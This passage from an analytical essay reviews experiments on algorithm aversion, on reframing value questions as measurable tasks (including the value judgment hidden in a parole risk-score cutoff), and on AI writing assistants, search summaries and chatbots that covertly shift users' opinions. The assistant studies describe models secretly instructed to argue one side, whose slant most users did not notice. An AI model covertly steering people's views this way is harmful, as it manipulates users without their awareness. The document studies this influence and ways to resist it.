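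The preference and the willingness to pay are direct evidence of algorithm aversion. The difference in generosity is harder to interpret because the human and AI advice differed in content. Babin and Chauhan report that human advice was more specific and appealed more to norms, while AI advice guided people's reasoning and brought up risk and strategy. Someone who reads that decent people share may give more than someone who reads about risk, regardless of who wrote the advice. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of reluctance to defer to machines from the persuasive effect of what the humans wrote.

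The source mattered less when the human and AI advice was equivalent. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, found that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest, whether it came from an AI or a human. If people had deferred to their advisor's moral judgment, the advice to be honest should have worked too. Many may have welcomed permission to do what they already wanted to do.

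### Moral and non-moral decisions

Nearly all these experiments used only moral or social decisions, so they cannot show whether people resist machines more on moral questions than on others. The neutral conversations in Teng and colleagues' study, which were about cats and dogs, do not provide this comparison, because nobody rated cats and dogs before and after the conversation, and the chatbot did not try to change anyone's view of them.

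*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) is the exception. It reports two studies with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced both moral and non-moral decisions, about as much as an expert's advice did. Decisions that depend on negative emotions were especially hard to influence, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect, so resistance to advice did not follow the division between moral and non-moral decisions. People who worry more about making mistakes were more open to advice from either ChatGPT or an expert. Trust in AI made no difference, as in Tamura and colleagues' experiment.

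These results count against the second and third premises of the argument from resistance. People can trust a machine less than a human and still shift their moral judgments towards its advice, and in most of the direct comparisons they shifted about as far as they did for a human. The evidence that people defer to machines is weaker than the evidence that machines influence them, because it comes mainly from the two experiments in which recommendations without reasons worked as well as recommendations with them.

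The dilemmas were also unlike most contested value questions. Few people have a settled view about a runaway trolley or an uncle's laptop, while many have held the same view of abortion for decades. In Tamura and colleagues' switch dilemma, less confident participants were more likely to change sides. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people with the most clearly ranked values declined to consult any AI advisor in 17 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent among those with the most evenly balanced values. So a chatbot would probably change fewer minds about abortion than about trolleys. But a friend or a priest would face the same difficulty, because people who are sure of a moral view have little reason to adopt anyone else's.

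## Making value questions look objective

The argument's fourth premise is that resistance to machine judgment will last, and that nobody can easily remove or get around it. But if people resist a machine because a question looks subjective or moral, a company or government might weaken the resistance without improving the machine. It could present the question as a matter of measurement, or put the machine's answer where people do not notice it.

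### Describing a task as measurable

In Facebook advertisements run by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, a human dating adviser drew far more interest than an algorithm. The researchers also tried to change how objective a task seems. They told some participants how much quantitative analysis, compared with intuition, could help in recommending films and romantic partners. They report that this made the tasks seem more objective and made the algorithm's recommendations seem much more reliable.

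Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes two Facebook advertisements for an algorithm's dating advice. One only offered the advice, while the other added that, according to studies, "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date. The second drew more clicks.

The added line made dating sound measurable, but it also promised that the method works, and some viewers may have clicked only because of that promise. Both advertisements offered an algorithm, and the same line might have helped a human matchmaker who worked from questionnaires just as much. The result suggests that such wording increases the use of an algorithm, but not that it narrows the gap between algorithms and humans.

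Another experiment varied the descriptions of both the task and the machine. Participants could rely on an algorithm to predict the future value of a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Some also read about algorithms that create art and music and understand emotions. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.22 when the task seemed subjective and the algorithm did not seem humanlike, and between 0.36 and 0.41 in the other three conditions. Making the task seem objective or the algorithm seem humanlike was enough to remove most or all of the shortfall, and doing both added little.

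This fits Castelo and colleagues' view that people doubt that machines are good at tasks that seem to need feeling or intuition. Bigman and Gray had no such success when they gave a medical computer an expressive voice, perhaps because their machine claimed to have emotions, whereas Castelo and colleagues gave real examples of what algorithms can do. The tasks also differed, since predicting a stock index is not a moral decision.

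That difference limits what the experiments imply for contested value questions. A stock index will have a definite value next month whatever drives it, so everyone could assume that there was an answer, and the descriptions changed only people's beliefs about how to find it. Similarly, a woman who learns that data can help her choose a partner has changed her mind only about the method. To accept a measurement as the answer to whether abortion is wrong, she would have to change her mind about what kind of question it is, and most participants in the surveys of folk metaethics did not think it has an objectively correct answer.

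The evidence on reframing is also thinner than the total of more than 56,000 participants suggests. Nearly all of them were in the two advertising experiments, and the four laboratory studies had only a little over 1,400 participants combined.

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average reduction was 0.23, in units almost identical to Cohen's d. This is close to the average aversion of 0.21 in Zehnle and colleagues' consumer studies, but the two collections cover different experiments, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. Capogrosso and colleagues divided the remedies into those that changed the human, the algorithm or the context of the interaction. Changes to the context worked best, with an average reduction of 0.55.

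Crediting objective framing with that 0.55 would be a mistake. In their abstract, Capogrosso and colleagues do not report how many of the 89 effects involved such framing. They mention it, along with telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, as a promising approach for future research to test. This suggests that few of the effects involved objective framing.

A number may make a choice look objective even if nobody describes the task differently. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021), participants took a sham personality test and received a supposedly personal report that was the same for everyone. They then looked at photographs of eight invented politicians for two seconds each and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to vote for them. For some participants, four of the photographs carried a badge reading "+90%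 compatibility". The badge made people more willing to vote for those candidates (d = 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.49 in a later one). When the photographs showed possible dates, the effects were smaller (d = 0.24 and 0.21) and neither was statistically significant.

Agudo and Matute speculate that the badge worked better in politics because a political choice seems more objective than a romantic one, but they did not ask participants whether it seemed so. No participant received a human's recommendation, so the experiments cannot show that people preferred the machine's. Apart from the badge, the voters saw only a face, whereas real voters usually know a candidate's party. But real compatibility scores exist, and whoever designs one has to decide how much a voter's opinion on taxes should count relative to her opinion on abortion, a decision that a percentage on a badge would not show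 her.

### The value judgment inside a score

Presenting a task as measurable sometimes corrects a mistake. For example, the jokes a person has liked help predict which others she will like, though people may think data is no use in judging humour.

When the answer also depends on values, the same kind of description can hide part of the question. Take a parole decision:

1. A parole board asks whether a prisoner should go free. It has to forecast what he will do and decide how much risk the public should bear. It may also consider whether he has shown remorse and served long enough for what he did.
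2. A software company replaces this with a question that a program can learn to answer from past records: will the police arrest him again within two years? Remorse and just punishment have now dropped out. An arrest for shoplifting may count as much as an arrest for assault.
3. The program compares him with past prisoners and puts his risk at 30 percent.
4. Someone at the company chooses a cutoff, and the program labels every prisoner above it "high risk".
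5. The board sees the label and keeps him in prison.

Only the third step is purely a forecast. The cutoff in the fourth step depends on which mistake is worse: releasing someone who will offend again, or detaining someone who would not. Suppose the first mistake is *r* times as bad as the second, and the prisoner's risk is *p*. The expected harm of releasing him is then *p* × *r*, and the expected harm of detaining him is 1 − *p*. Release does less harm when

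*p* < 1 / (1 + *r*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the cutoff is 50 percent, so the prisoner with a 30 percent risk goes free. If releasing a reoffender is four times as bad, the cutoff is 20 percent and he stays in prison, even though the forecast is the same.

The effect is easier to see in a larger group. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 people eligible for parole. The program correctly puts the risk at 10 percent for 400 of them, 30 percent for 300, and 60 percent for the remaining 300.

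| Cutoff | Prisoners released | Released, then arrested again | Detained without need | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 40 | 330 | 63% |
| 50% | 700 | 130 | 120 | 75% |

Raising the cutoff from 20 to 50 percent frees 300 more people, 90 of whom the police will arrest again and 210 of whom they won't. Data can establish those numbers, but not whether freeing the 210 justifies freeing the 90.

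The last column also contains a value judgment, because accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally. For someone who thinks that releasing a reoffender is four times as bad as the other mistake, the lower cutoff does less harm, with a total of 4 × 40 + 330 = 490 compared with 4 × 130 + 120 = 640. The company could truthfully advertise the higher cutoff of 50 percent as more accurate, and a board could adopt it without realising that it had taken a position on how much risk the public should bear.

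Bigman and Gray's participants objected strongly to a computer that openly decided on parole, so people might not easily accept a value question as objective. A program that only supplies a label may not provoke the same objection, because the parole board still makes the decision. But if the board nearly always follows the label, whoever set the cutoff has decided most of the cases.

A chatbot could do something similar with a contested value question. A man who would reject its verdict on whether eating meat is wrong might still ask which of five dinners causes the least animal suffering. To rank beef against chicken, the chatbot has to assume how much one cow's suffering counts compared with the suffering of the many chickens needed for the same amount of meat, but he may take the ranking as a fact about farming.

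A score can hide or expose such choices, depending on whether the people who use it can see and change the assumptions behind it. A board that decides case by case also trades one mistake against the other, usually without saying at what rate. If the company published its cutoff and let the board change *r*, its members would have to discuss a value judgment they had previously made without stating it.

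### Machines as the less biased judge

People may also turn to a machine because they distrust the human who would otherwise judge them. Researchers call the difference in perceived objectivity between a machine and the human alternative "relative algorithmic objectivity". It can rise when the human seems less objective, even if people's opinion of the machine hasn't improved.

The idea comes from experiments on women's careers. In the first, 76 unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would assess their chances of finding work, and a favourable assessment could earn them a bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 66 percent when the person was a man and 39 percent when the person was a woman. In a second experiment, 164 women imagined applying for their dream job, and 46 percent chose the algorithm over a man, compared with 25 percent over a woman.

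In a third experiment, 288 women judged how objective each evaluator seemed. On average, they considered the algorithm somewhat more objective than a male manager and somewhat less objective than a female one, but the difference between these comparisons narrowly missed statistical significance. They leaned towards the human in both cases, though less when the human was a man. The evidence that women's choices depend on the manager's gender is therefore stronger than the evidence that perceived objectivity explains why.

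*For Me or Against Me* reports in its first four studies that when a decision went against people, they considered it fairer and were more willing to accept it if an AI had made it than if a human had. If the same were true in politics, the losing side might be especially willing to accept a machine's decision.

Political opponents often distrust each other, which can make a machine judge appealing. A supporter and an opponent of gun control may each expect the other's preferred judge to be biased, and both may see a machine as nonpartisan. Hiring differs from such disputes because the applicant and the employer agree, at least officially, that the best-qualified person should get the job, and a biased evaluator departs from that standard. Opponents on abortion share no such standard. Even a judge with no personal stake or prejudice would need a view about the moral status of a fetus, and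 so would a machine.

The women in these experiments also preferred a human when she seemed likely to be on their side, and a voter can usually find someone who shares her politics. If relative objectivity carries over to politics, a machine should appeal most as a referee between people who reject each other's choice of judge, and least as a private adviser to someone with like-minded friends. Even as a referee, it might lose its appeal once one side suspected the company that built it. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments involved a political dispute.

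### Opinions in writing suggestions and search results

People who read a risk score or choose an evaluator know that a machine is making an assessment, but they may not know this when the machine is helping them with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

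Participants who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant, so they were not just accepting text to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effect size (d) for the shift in opinion was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

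Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and more than half called them balanced and reasonable. Only about 20 percent of this group thought the assistant had influenced their argument. Among participants the assistant agreed with, just 10 percent saw any imbalance.

The effects on opinion were small, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistant very one-sided. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. A March 2026 study by some of the same researchers covered more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in its two experiments. Those who saw biased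 suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three-quarters of those with an assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced.

PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* adds that participants moved away from the views they first reported, while the control group did not. The suggestions had a stronger effect than a plain list of the same arguments, so the arguments alone cannot explain the shift. People may partly infer what they think from what they find themselves writing, a possibility Jakesch and colleagues raised about their own results. This cannot fully explain the shift among participants who accepted no suggestions, but reading a suggestion mid-sentence may still have changed what they considered next.

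Most of these participants did not realise that the assistant was giving a judgment, so they were not deferring to it. This may weaken the argument from resistance more than deference would, because the machine shifted people's views on contested value questions without their having to trust its moral judgment.

People using search engines may also not think that they are getting advice. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues, with an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, the summaries moved readers' attitudes towards the side they emphasised, by a d of about 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms. Summaries emphasising harms also reduced support for related policies (d = 0.23), but those emphasising benefits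 had no reliable effect on it.

People who trusted AI more were generally more responsive to the summaries, whereas trust had not mattered in some of the experiments on moral advice. People who knew little about an issue were also more responsive to summaries about benefits. But a health summary mostly supplies facts, and it is reasonable to change one's attitude after learning that something is harmful. Any value judgment lies in the decision to mention harms and leave out benefits, which a reader who sees only the summary cannot notice.

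### Recognising a value question

People can object to a machine's answer to a value question only if they recognise that the answer depends on values and that the machine is giving an answer. The reoffending score obscures the role of values because its cutoff looks like a technical setting. Everyone knows that the death penalty is a moral issue, but the writing assistant obscures the fact that it is giving an answer, because a suggested phrase looks like help with a sentence. If people object more to an algorithm's decision the more it seems to involve morality, as Dietvorst and Bartels found, they should object less when they overlook the decision's moral side.

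Warnings did not restore people's resistance in the 2026 study of writing assistants, though they should have restored some of it if recognition is what people lack. The researchers warned some participants before they wrote and informed others immediately afterwards, and neither group shifted any less. Mor Naaman, an information scientist on the team, said that "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

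A warning did help in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The topics included housing policy and whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. Some participants first read a warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. Without the warning, views moved by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by about 48 percent.

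That percentage makes the effect look larger than it was in absolute terms, since Orchinik and Rand found an average reduction of only about 2 points. Some people who had just read about manipulation may also have reported less change because they did not want to seem gullible. But the warning did not reliably lower participants' trust in generative AI as a whole, so it seems to have made them more careful about that particular conversation.

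Warnings may have worked in one setting and not the other because a chatbot that argues against someone's opinion is plainly trying to persuade her, so once warned, she knows what to be wary of. A writing assistant offers a few words at a time, and she may accept or ignore them without considering the overall case they make. The warnings may also have differed in strength. Science News compares the one in the writing study to the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, whereas Naaman says participants learned the AI would be biased. If Science News is right, the warning may have made people look for factual errors instead of a slant.

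Orchinik and Rand also told some participants which side the chatbot would take. This protected them no better than the general warning, so more detailed knowledge of a machine's bias does not necessarily produce more resistance. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots discussed defence spending in terms of particular values and shifted people's attitudes without presenting themselves as persuaders. Recognising the chatbot's bias did not protect people here either, although those who already knew more about AI were somewhat less susceptible. Some users whose values conflicted with the chatbot's moved further away from its position.

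Recognition therefore seems to make resistance possible without guaranteeing it. A general warning about persuasion would also do little for a parole board that uses a risk score, because the software company may not be trying to persuade anyone and the forecast may be accurate. To object to the value judgment in the cutoff, the board would have to know that someone chose the cutoff and that a different one would have changed which prisoners were released.
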